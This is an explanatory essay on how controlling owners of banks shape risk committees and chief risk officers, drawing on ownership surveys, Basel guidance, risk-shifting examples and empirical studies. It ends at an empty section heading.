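# Risk committees and risk officers at banks with a controlling owner

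## Who controls banks, and what risk committees and risk officers do

A board risk committee is a group of a bank's directors assigned to oversee the risks it takes. A chief risk officer is the executive who measures those risks and can object to decisions that exceed the bank's limits. The committee, the officer and the rules that connect them to the board make up the bank's risk governance. International guidance calls for every large bank to have a risk committee and a chief risk officer, whoever owns it.

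In most countries a large bank also has a controlling owner, meaning a person, family or state with enough votes to choose the board. The risk committee's members then owe their seats to the owner, and the risk officer answers to a board the owner chose. Founders have similar control at several of the companies that train the most capable AI models, so those companies may be able to learn something from banks' experience.

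Suppose one family holds 60 percent of the votes in a mid-sized bank. A property developer applies for a $180 million loan, which exceeds the bank's own $150 million limit for a single borrower, and the chief risk officer objects. The head of the family has known the developer for twenty years, thinks, perhaps correctly, that the land is worth far more than the appraisal, and wants the loan made. The officer can take the objection to the risk committee, and the committee can take it to the full board, but she has the votes to elect the directors on both, so the objection can fail even if everyone acts honestly.

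### Who controls large banks

Most large banks have a controlling owner. Caprio, Laeven and Levine (2003), in *Governance and Bank Valuation*, traced the ownership of 244 listed banks in 44 countries, taking up to ten of the largest in each country at the end of 2001. They started with every shareholder who had more than 5 percent of a bank's votes. If that shareholder was a company, they traced its shareholders in turn until they reached the ultimate owner. They classified a bank as having a controlling owner if one ultimate owner controlled at least 10 percent of the votes, directly or through other companies, and as widely held otherwise.

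| Who controls the bank | Average country | All 244 banks |
|---|---|---|
| A family or individual | 39% | 34% |
| No one (widely held) | 25% | 30% |
| A state | 14% | 18% |
| A trust, foundation or similar body | 14% | 9% |
| A widely held financial company | 7% | 7% |
| A widely held non-financial company | 2% | 1% |

The columns differ because the first gives every country equal weight, so the one bank from Argentina counts as much as the ten from the United States combined. In both columns, family control is the most common type, and widely held banks are a minority.

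Bank ownership differs greatly between countries. All eight Canadian banks in the sample were widely held, as were nine of the ten American ones, while 21 of the 44 countries had no widely held banks in the sample. Families controlled all five Malaysian banks and eight of the ten in the Philippines. The state controlled all nine in India. In countries where legal protection of small shareholders was above the median, 52 percent of banks were widely held, compared with 17 percent elsewhere. Caprio and colleagues take this to mean that small investors buy bank shares more readily when the law stops insiders from exploiting them. In the early 2000s, about 40 percent of countries also limited the stake that any one shareholder could hold in a bank, according to de Haan and Vlahu's survey, *Corporate governance of banks* (2013).

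Setting the threshold for control as low as 10 percent of the votes matters less than one might expect. Caprio and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a threshold of 20 percent, and most of the controlling owners they found were not close to the cutoff. The controlling owner's share of the votes averaged 33 percent across all 244 banks, counting widely held banks as zero, and about 47 percent when those banks are excluded.

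The age of the data is a bigger concern, and the newer counts are narrower. Véron (2017), in *The governance and ownership of significant euro-area banks*, sorted the 97 largest or otherwise most important banking groups headquartered in the euro area. Only 15 had dispersed ownership, which for Véron usually meant that no shareholder had more than 10 percent. Governments or public bodies ran 31, a private shareholder with an outright majority controlled 14, and 22 had no majority owner but at least one minority shareholder with real influence. The remaining 15 were cooperatives, which belong to their customers. The 15 dispersed banks held 44 percent of the 97 groups' combined assets, and the 14 with a private majority owner held less than 3 percent, so private majority control in the euro area is mostly found at smaller banks. The European Central Bank (ECB) now directly supervises 112 banking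 groups, which still differ considerably in ownership structure, according to an ECB contribution to Eurofi's *Diversity of the EU banking sector* (2026).

*Bank ownership around the world* (Panizza, 2024) provides much broader data on state ownership, covering more than 6,500 banks in 181 countries from 1995 to 2020. It weights each bank's assets by the government's stake in the bank. In advanced economies, the state's share fell from 15 percent in 1995 to 6 percent in 2008, rose to 9 percent after governments rescued banks in the financial crisis, and fell to 5 percent by 2020. In emerging and developing economies, it fell from 24 percent in 1995 to 14 percent by 2015, then edged up to 15 or 16 percent. The paper does not record family ownership, so the 2001 figures are still the best guide to it across countries, though some of them are surely out of date.

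### Votes and losses in a pyramid

An owner's voting rights are the share of a bank's votes that the owner controls. Cash-flow rights are the share of the bank's profits and losses that goes to the owner. The two are equal for someone who holds ordinary shares directly in the bank. They differ when the owner holds the bank through another company, an arrangement called a pyramid.

Take an owner with 51 percent of a holding company, which in turn has 51 percent of a bank. The owner's majority decides how the holding company votes, and the holding company's majority decides who sits on the bank's board. The owner therefore commands the whole 51 percent block. Profits and losses shrink at each step, however, and the owner's share of them is the product of the two stakes:

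0.51 × 0.51 = 0.26

If the bank loses $100 million, the owner bears about $26 million of it. The other shareholders of the holding company bear $25 million, and the bank's outside shareholders bear $49 million. The control gap, which is voting rights minus cash-flow rights, is 25 percentage points. If the owner adds a second holding company on top, again with a 51 percent stake, the owner still controls the bank but bears only about 13 percent of its losses.

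Caprio and colleagues computed both figures for each bank in this way. They treated a 10 percent stake as enough to control an intermediate company, so an owner with 10 percent of the holding company in the example would count as controlling 51 percent of the bank's votes while bearing 5 percent of its losses. The 10 percent threshold is reasonable when the other 90 percent is spread among small investors, but less so otherwise.

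The gaps they found vary widely. In Brazil, the controlling owners of the sampled banks had on average 83 percent of the votes and 42 percent of the cash-flow rights. In Portugal the averages were 44 and 18 percent. In India, where the state held its banks more or less directly, they were 66 and 62 percent. La Porta, Lopez-De-Silanes and Shleifer (1999), in *Corporate Ownership Around the World*, had already found a similar pattern among large companies in 27 wealthy economies, where controlling shareholders typically have power well beyond their cash-flow rights. The size of the gap is one influence on an owner's appetite for risk.

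### An ordinary year for the committee and the officer

Most of the work of risk committees and risk officers is routine. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body that writes standards for banks and for supervisors (the public authorities that license and inspect banks), wrote the standard description of this work. It appears in *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015), which replaced guidance from 2010, and in a text dated January 2026 in the *Basel Consolidated Guidelines* (2026).

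The year's work starts from the bank's risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk the bank is willing to take in pursuit of its business plan. The bank sets this out in a written statement, which includes figures relative to earnings, capital and liquidity, and some non-numerical rules, for instance on money laundering. Senior management may write the first draft. The chief risk officer helps the board develop the statement, the risk committee discusses it and makes a recommendation, and the board adopts it.

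A statement of this kind is too general to settle whether to make a particular loan, so the risk officer turns it into limits. A limit is a specific figure for a business line, a subsidiary, a type of risk or a concentration of lending, such as the $150 million ceiling for a single borrower in the example above. Loan officers and traders take risks within the limits and are the first to answer for those risks. The risk officer's staff, who should have no part in earning revenue, measure the same risks separately. Internal auditors then check the work of both groups. Bankers call this arrangement the three lines of defence.

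The officer reports regularly to the committee on the risks the bank is running, how much of each limit it has used, which limits it has breached and what management plans to do about the breaches. The committee reviews the bank's risk policies at least once a year and also checks whether the pay system rewards people for profits without regard to the risks behind them. The officer's staff run stress tests, which estimate what the bank would lose in events such as a deep recession or a fall in property prices. They also give their view of new products and large transactions before the bank commits to them.

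For the developer's loan, escalation matters most. Under the Basel guidance, when a business unit wants to exceed a limit, the risk staff may direct it to reduce the exposure or to hedge it by taking an offsetting position. The bank can also accept the excess for a time. In that case the risk staff should report the exemption to the board, if it is material, and monitor the position to see that it stays within what the bank approved. The loan can therefore go through at $180 million, with the officer's objection on file, as long as the board knows about the excess and accepts it.

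How much the chief risk officer can do alone depends on the bank. Some banks give the officer a seat on the credit committee, the group of managers that approves large loans. The Basel Committee warns that an officer who voted for a loan may find it hard to criticise it later. It notes that some banks prefer to give the officer a veto without a vote to approve. This is about the strongest power the guidance describes for the officer, and the Basel Committee does not ask all banks to grant it. The risk committee has no final say either. It advises the board, which remains responsible even for work it delegates.

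### What the Basel Committee asks for, and what it asks of owners

The Basel guidance is the closest thing to a common standard, and its requirements for the risk committee and the risk officer are fairly demanding. It is not law, however. Each country's authorities decide how to apply it, and smaller or simpler banks can do less.

Every systemically important bank, whose failure could damage the wider financial system, should have a risk committee. The Basel Committee strongly recommends one for other banks, depending on their size and risks. The risk committee should be separate from the audit committee. Most of its members should be independent, and some should have experience managing risk. Its chair should be an independent director who does not chair the board or any other committee.

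The chief risk officer should not hold a second job, such as finance chief or head of operations, or be responsible for any business that earns revenue. The officer should report directly to the board or its risk committee and be able to meet with either one without executives present. The board or the committee should approve the officer's appointment, pay, budget and dismissal. If the officer loses the post, the bank should say so publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

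These provisions protect the risk officer mainly against the chief executive, who cannot simply fire an officer for unwelcome advice because that decision belongs to the directors. The protection is weaker when the pressure comes from the person who selects the directors, and the guidance offers much less for that case. Directors owe their duties to the bank as a whole, regardless of who appointed them, and the board should make sure that an owner's appointees understand this. Where a controlling shareholder selects the board members, the board "may wish to set out specific procedures or conduct periodic reviews" to help them do their duty. Most of the guidance on committees and risk officers uses the word "should", so the choice of "may wish" looks deliberate. The suggestion is also addressed to the board that the owner selected. The Committee says that shareholder rights are not its main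 subject and refers readers to the corporate governance principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

The Basel Committee's definition of an independent director excludes anyone under undue influence from the bank's owners or management, which is stricter than rules that consider only ties to management. The Committee also says the board should review transactions with related parties, such as the owner's other businesses, and restrict them where appropriate, for example by requiring market terms. It sees a potential conflict of interest when a state both owns and supervises a bank, and asks for full administrative separation of the two functions.

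None of this would settle the case of the developer's loan. If the developer has no business ties to the family, the related-party rules do not apply. If the board approves the exemption, the bank has followed its own procedure. The bank must make a public announcement only if the officer loses the job, so it does not have to disclose an objection by an officer who is overruled and stays. The board's minutes should record the decision and may record the dissent, and the supervisor can ask to see them.

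## Why a controlling owner may want more risk, or less

The head of the family in the earlier example can push the developer's loan through over the risk officer's objection. Whether she would want to do so depends on how the bank's gains and losses affect her. Two features of the law make risk more attractive. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested in the bank but do not have to pay its remaining debts. Under deposit insurance, a public fund repays depositors, usually up to a limit, if the bank cannot.

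### How limited liability and deposit insurance reward risk

In a simplified example, one person owns all the shares of a bank. The bank has 8 of equity, which is the owner's money, and 92 of insured deposits, which earn no interest. It lends out all 100. The owner can choose safe loans, which return 103 for certain, or risky loans, which return 116 or 84 with equal chance.

| | Loans return | Depositors receive | Owner receives | Insurer pays |
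|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe loans | 103 | 92 | 11 | 0 |
| Risky loans, good outcome | 116 | 92 | 24 | 0 |
| Risky loans, bad outcome | 84 | 92 | 0 | 8 |
| Risky loans, average | 100 | 92 | 12 | 4 |

The risky loans return 3 less on average, but the owner expects 12 from them instead of 11 because the insurer covers the shortfall in the bad outcome. That costs the insurer 4 on average, of which 1 goes to the owner and 3 is lost through the loans' lower return. Economists call this risk-shifting.

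Without insurance, depositors who could see the bank's plans would demand a promise of 100 instead of 92 to break even on the risky loans, because they would get 100 half the time and 84 the other half. That would leave the owner with 16 or nothing, 8 on average, so she would choose the safe loans. Insured depositors have no reason to ask for more. Uninsured depositors can also go uncompensated for the risk if the owner switches to riskier loans after taking their money, a problem described in a column on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise research.

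The temptation also depends on how much equity the bank has. If the owner had put in 20 and depositors 80, the risky loans would bring her either 36 or 4, an average of 20, while the safe loans would bring her 23. In this example she is indifferent when equity is 10 and prefers the safe loans when it is higher. This is a large part of the case for capital requirements, which set a minimum for a bank's equity. The temptation therefore grows as a bank loses money and its equity shrinks. With only 2 of equity left, the risky loans are worth 9 to the owner on average and the safe loans 5.

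An owner who holds only part of the bank ranks the choices the same way. The owner at the top of the earlier pyramid, with 26 percent of the cash-flow rights, would expect about 3.1 from the risky loans and 2.9 from the safe ones. A control gap therefore does not make an owner prefer this kind of gamble, but it does make the bank's profits matter less to her relative to whatever else she can get from the bank, such as loans to her other businesses.

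A salaried chief executive sees the same choice differently. If she owns no shares, she earns the same whether the loans return 103 or 116, and she probably loses her job if they return 84. She may also have skills worth most at her present bank and privileges that come with running it, according to the VoxEU column. Shares and stock options would bring her closer to the owner's view, but bank managers often hold little stock. The chief risk officer, also salaried, has similar reasons for caution.

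At a widely held bank, shareholders who want more risk have trouble imposing it on cautious managers, whereas a controlling owner can replace the managers. By this reasoning, if the owner's wealth is spread over so many investments that she can easily bear the loss of one, her bank should be riskier than a widely held one.

### Laeven and Levine's test across 48 countries

*Bank governance, regulation and risk taking* (Laeven and Levine, 2009) is the best-known test of this prediction. The estimates below come from the working paper of the same title (Laeven and Levine, 2008) and differ slightly from the published ones. The sample included up to ten of the largest listed banks in each of 48 countries, at most 296 banks in total. On average, the sampled banks held over 80 percent of their country's banking assets. The ownership data were for 2001 and built on the work of Caprio and colleagues.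 The ownership measure was the cash-flow rights of each bank's largest owner, or zero if nobody had 10 percent of the votes.

They measured risk mainly with the z-score, which they could calculate for 288 banks from accounts for 1996 to 2001:

z = (ROA + equity/assets) / standard deviation of ROA

ROA, or return on assets, is profit divided by total assets. Suppose a bank's ROA averages 1 percent with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and its equity is 8 percent of its assets. Its z-score is (1 + 8) / 1.5 = 6, so its ROA would have to fall six standard deviations below average to wipe out its equity. A higher score means a safer bank. Country averages ranged from less than 1 in Thailand to over 66 in Austria. Laeven and Levine used the logarithm of z so that a few very high scores would not dominate.

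Banks whose largest owner had more cash-flow rights were riskier. An increase of one standard deviation in those rights, or 28 percentage points, went with a fall of 0.42 in the logarithm of z. For a typical bank in the sample, that is a drop in z from about 16 to about 11. This estimate adjusts only for the bank's revenue growth. Comparing banks only with others in the same country cut the effect by about half, to a drop from 16 to roughly 13, and left it just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The smaller estimate is the better guide because it removes the effect of anything that makes all the banks in a country riskier.

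The association held when the threshold for control was raised to 20 percent of votes, when widely held banks were left out, and when the volatility of the bank's share price replaced the z-score. It also held for z-scores from 2002 to 2004, though that sample had far fewer banks. State-owned banks did not differ significantly from the rest, even though a government may have political aims that a private owner lacks. The association was weaker where the law protected small shareholders well, and it was not significant in the countries with the strongest protection.

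Laeven and Levine estimated how a bank's risk changes when its country's capital rules become stricter by one standard deviation on an index. Risk falls by 0.3 standard deviations at a widely held bank, but rises by 0.2 at a bank whose largest owner has 50 percent of the cash-flow rights. The estimates imply that stricter rules go from reducing risk to increasing it when the largest owner has about 30 percent. Deposit insurance and limits on banks' side businesses, such as insurance and real estate, were associated with more risk at banks with a 50 percent owner, but with no significant difference in risk at widely held banks.

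Capital requirements are meant to make banks safer, but they could do the opposite. One explanation is that extra equity makes owning a bank less profitable, and that a powerful owner makes up for this with riskier loans. In the example above, equity of 12 would be enough to deter the owner from making the risky loans, but not from making loans that return 130 or 60. Those would be worth 21 to shareholders on average, against 15 for the safe loans. A capital requirement only works if somebody also stops the owner from switching to even riskier loans, and inside the bank that is the job of the risk committee and the risk officer.

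The capital result warrants caution, however, because the abstract of an earlier draft, Laeven and Levine (2006), *Corporate Governance, Regulation, and Bank Risk Taking*, reported that capital requirements do not affect bank risk at all. That finding may have been an average over all banks, in which opposite effects cancel out, but it suggests that the answer depends on the design of the test.

### What a comparison of banks cannot prove

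Laeven and Levine compared different banks over a single period, so their results cannot show that large owners cause risk. Risk could instead affect ownership, since small investors may avoid banks whose loans are hard to judge and leave them to large owners. Something else, such as weak courts, could also produce both concentrated ownership and risky lending. In addition, the main z-scores cover the six years up to the date of the ownership data, so they mostly measure risk from before ownership was recorded. Those years include the East Asian crisis of 1997. They dropped one country at a time to see whether any of them drove the result, but that would not remove the influence of a whole region.

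Laeven and Levine tried to address reverse causation. In one test, they predicted each owner's stake from the average stake at other banks in the same country, since they reasoned that one bank's risks do not determine who owns its competitors. The estimated effect was larger than before. This test helps address the concern about individual banks, but does little about weak courts, which affect every bank in the country. They also checked 200 of the banks again in 2005 and found that ownership had barely changed except after mergers and similar events. Ownership evidently does not respond to short-run changes in risk, but its stability also leaves few chances to observe the same bank with and without a large owner. They called their results "initial, descriptive findings".

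The evidence is stronger for one link in the argument, that bankers take more risk when they have less to lose. In *For Richer, for Poorer*, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) compared New England banks between 1867 and 1880. They used state laws that put a wife's property out of reach of her husband's creditors if the couple married after the law passed, which left the banker with less of the household's wealth at stake. Banks run by these later-married managers borrowed more relative to their equity, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were greatest for the bankers whose liability fell the most. Because a banker's wedding date has little obvious connection with his bank's loans, this study is much closer to an experiment than a comparison of countries is. However, it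 concerns managers' personal liability, not control of the votes.

### Why a family might be cautious

The New England result also supports the argument that a controlling owner may want less risk. If bankers take more risk when they have less to lose, a family with its whole fortune in one bank should take less. In the example, the risky loans bring the owner an average gain of 1 but leave her with nothing half the time. An owner whose only asset is the bank would probably refuse those odds, though someone with a hundred other investments could accept them.

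A family whose bank fails can also lose future profits, the children's jobs and the standing of the family name, none of which appear in the bank's accounts. Suppose these are worth 3 to the owner. The safe loans are then worth 14 to her. The risky ones are worth 27 or nothing, 13.5 on average, so she prefers the safe ones even if she does not dislike risk. In this example, any value above 2 for the future profits, jobs and name would lead her to the same choice.

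Supervisors can increase what a controlling owner stands to lose. López-Puertas Lamy (2012), in *How does Ownership Structure influence Bank Risk?*, notes that when a bank runs short of capital, its supervisor can press the controlling owner to put in more money, and she will probably lose control if she refuses. The supervisor cannot put the same pressure on thousands of small shareholders. A controlling owner's liability may therefore be less limited in practice than it is in law.

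This caution can disappear when the bank is close to failure. Suppose earlier losses have left the bank owing 104 against the same 100 of loans. The safe loans return only 103, so if the bank makes them it is certain to fail, and the family loses the name and the jobs. If it makes the risky loans, it survives half the time. A family that cares a great deal about keeping its bank now has more reason to gamble than an investor who cares only about money. An owner's past caution is therefore a poor guide to what it will do in a crisis.

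### What studies of family banks found

The evidence on family owners is mixed, but more favourable than Laeven and Levine's result for large owners in general. Barry, Lepetit and Tarazi (2011), in *Ownership structure and risk in publicly held and privately owned banks*, studied 249 European commercial banks from 1999 to 2005 and found that those with larger family or individual stakes had safer assets and lower default risk. The difference appeared mainly at unlisted banks, and a change in family ownership made no difference to risk at listed ones.

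This need not contradict Laeven and Levine, who studied only large listed banks. An unlisted bank is harder to sell and is more likely to be most of what a family owns. Laeven and Levine looked for caution among owners with very large stakes and did not find it, but they had no data on the owners' other wealth. The argument for caution applies only when the stake is the family's entire fortune, and even a 60 percent stake in a bank can be a small part of what a family owns.

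Evidence from small American banks is consistent with that from unlisted European ones, but less direct. In 2015 the FDIC, which insures American deposits, analysed a survey of more than 1,350 community banks in three of its regions. Closely held banks had performed no worse than widely held ones over the previous six years, and those run by a manager from the ownership group or another insider had performed better. The sample was not random, and a bank can perform well without being low-risk.

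López-Puertas Lamy's study of American bank holding companies between 1997 and 2007 is the most useful for separating what an owner wants from the effect the owner has. She examined how the chief executive's pay responded to the share price and its volatility. Pay that rises with volatility rewards risk-taking. Banks with large owners tied pay more closely to the price and less closely to volatility, which lowered their risk, but they were still riskier overall. Both the reduction in risk through pay and the increase from other causes were strongest when the largest shareholder was a family.

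López-Puertas Lamy concludes that large owners do not want more risk as such and instruct their managers to be careful. In this account, owners endanger the bank through self-dealing, for instance by giving executive posts to relatives or having the bank lend to their own businesses. The evidence for caution is fairly direct, because pay contracts record what an owner chose to reward. The evidence for self-dealing is weaker, because it is inferred from risk that pay does not explain, which could have other causes. If the inference is right, limits on bonuses for risk-taking would do little at a family bank, and checks on dealings with the owner would do more.

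Studies of concentrated ownership disagree about whether it raises or lowers a bank's risk. Bellardini, Murro and Previtali (2024), in *Measuring the risk appetite of bank-controlling shareholders*, review several that found better loans and a lower risk of insolvency at banks with large owners, and at least one that found a higher risk of insolvency. Their own study covers 76 listed banks in the euro area and Britain from 2008 to 2017, and scores each bank by the creditworthiness of its main shareholders. Banks with less creditworthy shareholders were more profitable but had less capital. They treat a poor credit rating as a sign of an appetite for risk, which seems a doubtful measure. Where a financial shareholder had no rating and too little data to estimate one, they used its country's rating, so the score may partly reflect which countries were in trouble during the euro crisis.

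Better governance may not prevent excessive risk under every kind of owner. In *How corporate governance and ownership affect banks’ risk-taking in the MENA countries?*, Otero, Alaraj and Lado-Sestayo (2020) studied 165 banks in 13 countries of the Middle East and North Africa between 2005 and 2012, and found that good governance in the interests of shareholders could lead to excessive risk. This is consistent with the example at the start, since a board that served the owner perfectly would choose the risky loans.

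### The control gap before and after a crisis

In Laeven and Levine's data, the control gap had no significant association with the z-score, while cash-flow rights did. One would expect the gap to predict risk if owners with a large gap were especially reckless. The result also fits the arithmetic above, in which a smaller share of the profits scales down both choices equally. But their main z-scores cover calm and crisis years together, so an effect confined to either period could be hard to see.

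Bunkanwanicha, Gupta and Wiwattanakantang (2014), in *Family Business Groups and Organizational Structure*, studied 13 commercial banks and 36 finance companies listed in Thailand between 1992 and 1996, just before the crisis. Almost all belonged to wealthy families' business groups. The Ratanarak family, for example, directly owned only 0.18 percent of the Bank of Ayudhya, but holdings through 13 other companies gave it 31.6 percent of the votes and 21.4 percent of the cash-flow rights. Across the sample, families averaged 27.7 percent of the votes and 21.2 percent of the cash-flow rights, and the ratio between the two was unrelated to profitability in these years. The average gap of 6.5 percentage points is small compared with the 41 points that Caprio and colleagues found in Brazil, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of large gaps.

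A lender's position in the pyramid mattered far more. Lenders in the lower tiers had 50 percent more loan growth than those near the top, and their return on assets was 21 percent lower. Fast growth was dangerous because 30 to 40 percent of Thai bank lending was to real estate by 1996. When the crisis came, about 70 percent of the upper-tier lenders survived and stayed in family hands. Almost all of the lower-tier lenders were nationalised or had to be sold. The families' voting and cash-flow rights were very similar in both tiers, so neither those rights nor the gap between them can explain the difference.

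Bunkanwanicha and colleagues argue that the families deliberately put their risky lending where a failure would hurt them least. A family that loses a bank near the top of its pyramid also loses the companies held through that bank, while a bank at the bottom has few or none beneath it. The same family could therefore be cautious with one bank and reckless with another, depending on what else it would lose. The researchers acknowledge that they show only a correlation. Finance companies may also have been riskier than commercial banks regardless of their position in the pyramid. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that families take the same attitude to risk at every bank they control. A supervisor would learn more from a chart of the family's other holdings than from its stake in the bank alone.

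### Why long-lived family banks prove little

Some families have kept a bank going for generations. The Hoare family has owned C. Hoare & Co. in London since 1672. The Wallenbergs control Sweden's SEB, which grew out of a bank that a family member founded in 1856. Bunkanwanicha and colleagues also class Hong Kong's Bank of East Asia, founded in 1918, as the Li family's bank. Defenders of family control can fairly cite these banks as proof that it is compatible with sound banking over the long term.

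They are much weaker evidence that family control makes banks sound. Imagine 100 families that each own the bank in the example and choose the risky loans. After one round, about 50 of the banks have failed, and the other 50 have equity of 24, more than twice the 11 they would have had with safe loans. Anyone who saw only the survivors would think the families that made risky loans were better bankers than those that made safe ones. If the survivors pay out their profits and take the same risk again each round, about three banks are left after five rounds, with no losses on their records.

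The same problem affects some of the studies. A researcher who started looking at Thai family banks in 2001 would have found mainly the upper-tier ones. Laeven and Levine's sample includes only banks that were still listed at the end of that year, so it leaves out those that failed in the crisis. If banks with large owners failed more often than others, the sample will understate the danger of such owners. A fair count would include every family bank open at some early date, even those that have since disappeared.

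## How an owner's votes shape the risk committee

Shareholders elect a bank's directors, and the directors decide which of them will serve on the risk committee and who will chair it. An owner with most of the votes therefore shapes the committee indirectly, by deciding who joins the board and who stays on it.

According to BOK Financial's *Proxy Statement* (2026), for example, George Kaiser chairs the Oklahoma banking group's board and owns about 62.5 percent of its shares. All 15 directors stand for election every year, and each needs a majority of the votes at the annual meeting. The company told shareholders before the meeting that Kaiser planned to vote for all 15 nominees, which was enough to elect them even if every other shareholder voted against them. Every director needs his votes to stay on the board, but nothing in the document suggests that he has pressured any of them.

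### From the shareholder vote to the committee

At a widely held bank, no shareholder can decide an election alone, so the outcome depends heavily on who chooses the candidates. Chief executives used to have much influence over that choice. *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (Bebchuk and Hamdani, 2017) describes the American reforms that reduced that influence. Stock exchanges now require a nominating committee made up only of independent directors, and majority voting makes it easier for shareholders to reject a candidate. These reforms do little at a bank with a controlling owner, because nobody can win a seat without the owner's votes, whoever nominated them.

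The new board then fills its committees. Suppose the family bank from the earlier example has ten directors, three of whom have no ties to the family. The other seven can put all three on the risk committee and let one of them chair it, much as the Basel guidance asks. Or they can leave out the one who spoke against the developer's loan. Boards can usually change a committee's membership without asking shareholders, so this would attract less attention than removing a director. A widely held bank's board can also sideline a critic this way, but its outside shareholders can vote out the whole board if they object.

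A committee also depends on what the bank's staff tell it. In the United States, *Title 12* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the chief risk officer to report to the risk committee at least once a quarter. The officer must answer directly to both the committee and the chief executive, so that the chief executive is not the committee's only source. This is a sensible precaution against managers who hide bad news from the board. It is less useful against an owner, who can call the chief executive at any time and may know more about the bank than the committee does. Bebchuk and Hamdani also warn that an owner's directors may try to marginalise colleagues who answer to other shareholders.

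Removing a director mid-term can be burdensome because it takes a special shareholder meeting. An owner can instead wait and leave the director off the next list of candidates, and where terms last one year the wait is short. Open threats seem unusual, but they happen. In a 2015 case about the food company Dole, a Delaware court described how the controlling shareholder and one of his executives forced out a director who had opposed his plan for the company to buy back shares. Bebchuk and Hamdani think directors have an incentive to please the owner even without a threat, and may also feel grateful to the person who gave them the seat. Professional pride and legal duties also influence directors, but the law does not usually rely on those alone.

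Lin (2019) suggests in *Beyond Beholden* that gratitude and fear may only partly explain directors' loyalty to a controlling owner. Lin found that controlling shareholders also give "independent" directors senior jobs and board seats at other companies they control, so a director who gets along with the owner can hope for more than reappointment. The size of this reward depends on how many companies the owner controls and how far the owner alone makes the decisions. A family with a large business group, like those that owned the Thai lenders, has far more to offer than one whose only company is the bank. Independence rules mostly cover a director's past and present ties, so they miss the prospect of future rewards.

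### Whether ties to the owner disqualify a director

The American rule sets an independence test only for the chair of the risk committee, whereas the Basel guidance says a majority of members should be independent. The chair must not have worked for the banking group in the past three years, must not be a close relative of anyone who was an executive officer in that time, and must qualify as independent under stock-exchange standards. The Code of Federal Regulations sets the same test for the chair at groups with $100 billion or more in assets. One member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm.

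Stock-exchange standards for director independence mainly concern ties to management. For that reason, under the New York Stock Exchange's listing manual, owning even a large block of shares does not by itself disqualify a director (NYSE, 2026). A director does fail if, for example, the company paid the director more than $120,000 in a year, apart from board fees, within the past three years. "The company" includes a parent that consolidates the bank in its accounts, so employees of such a holding company are excluded too. Someone who works for an individual owner's other business is not automatically excluded unless that business has large enough dealings with the bank.

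The board must also find that the director has no material relationship with the company, but the owner elected that board. As worded, these rules would allow the head of a controlling family to chair the risk committee if neither she nor a close relative had recently held an executive post and the board found no other material relationship.

Delaware's courts, whose rulings govern many large American companies, rely on the independence of a controlled company's directors in some cases but not in others. In a 2004 case about Martha Stewart's company, the court held that even her 94 percent of the votes was not enough to create a reasonable doubt about the directors' independence. Yet when an owner buys out the remaining shareholders, the same courts refuse to rely on independent directors alone. Leo Strine, then a Delaware judge, compared the owner in such a deal to an 800-pound gorilla and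 the directors to "little chimpanzees". Bebchuk and Hamdani reply, reasonably, that directors who cannot restrain the owner in a buyout will not restrain the owner in other transactions either.

The European Union gives more weight to a director's ties to the owner. In 2005, the European Commission recommended that member states require independent directors to be independent of controlling shareholders. Some countries' definitions of independence still left out those ties, and Bebchuk and Hamdani cite Germany as an example. EU guidelines on the suitability of bank directors, as revised in 2021, presume that someone who represents or works for a controlling shareholder is not independent, although a bank can try to persuade its supervisor otherwise.

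Israel requires every public company to have at least two "external directors" who are independent of the controlling shareholder. The requirement is part of general company law and is not specific to risk committees. The law also gives other shareholders a say in electing these directors, which the American and EU definitions do not. This matters because a director with no ties to the owner still depends on the owner's votes if the owner alone decides the election.

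### What a controlled company can leave out

American exchanges exempt controlled companies from several governance rules. NYSE treats a company as controlled if one person, group or other company holds more than 50 percent of the votes for its directors. A controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors or independent nominating and pay committees, but it must disclose that it is using the exemption. It still needs an audit committee of at least three members, all independent. Nasdaq defines a controlled company the same way, according to Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *What is a NYSE Control Company Anyway?*.

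These exemptions affect the risk committee only indirectly, but the effect could be considerable. The American rule on risk committees requires one only at banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets, after a delay of about two years, and makes no exception for controlled companies. A listed bank with a majority owner could comply by having three independent directors, one of whom chairs the risk committee, while the owner's associates fill the rest of that committee and choose the candidates for the next board.

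Owners do not always use the freedom they have. BOK Financial counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, but most of its directors are independent and it has separate committees for risk, credit, audit and pay, according to Quartr's *BOK Financial (BOKF) Proxy filing summary*. At $52 billion, it is just above the size at which the federal rule begins. An owner may have good commercial reasons for not using that freedom, since outside investors will pay more for shares if the owner seems unlikely to take advantage of them.

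### Why large owners go with fewer risk committees

BOK may not be typical. Dupire and Slagmulder (2019), in *Risk governance of financial institutions*, collected data by hand on 54 banks and 33 insurance companies in Europe. Those with an owner holding more than 20 percent were less likely to have a risk committee and less likely to have a chief risk officer. Risk committees were more independent at state-controlled institutions and at those with more independent boards. Since the committee's members come from the board, the link with board independence suggests that exempting a company from having an independent board can weaken the committee too.

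Large owners may not want a risk committee to check them, because a committee and a risk officer who record their objections are inconvenient when the owner wants a developer's loan approved. Large owners may also need a committee less, because a family with 60 percent of the votes can watch the bank's managers itself, while thousands of small shareholders have to delegate the job. López-Puertas Lamy's inference about self-dealing fits the first explanation, and her finding that large owners restrain pay for risk-taking fits the second.

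The result for state-controlled institutions does not show which explanation is right. If powerful owners generally avoided scrutiny, one might expect states to avoid it too. But if monitoring by owners were the explanation, a state would also have more use for an independent committee, because a minister cannot follow a bank's lending as closely as a resident family can. Size could explain part of the pattern, since Véron found that private majority owners in the euro area mostly control smaller banks, which face lighter requirements. Dupire and Slagmulder report associations, and all of these influences would be hard to separate with 87 institutions.

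For depositors and the deposit insurer, the distinction matters less than it might seem. An owner who watches the managers closely makes sure that they do what she wants, which in the earlier example of risk-shifting was to make risky loans. Her personal attention can replace a risk committee as a check on the managers, but not as a check on her. Even if the generous explanation for the missing committees is right, these banks still lack a committee's check on the owner, which is the check that matters most at a bank with a controlling owner.

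### Directors whom the owner does not choose

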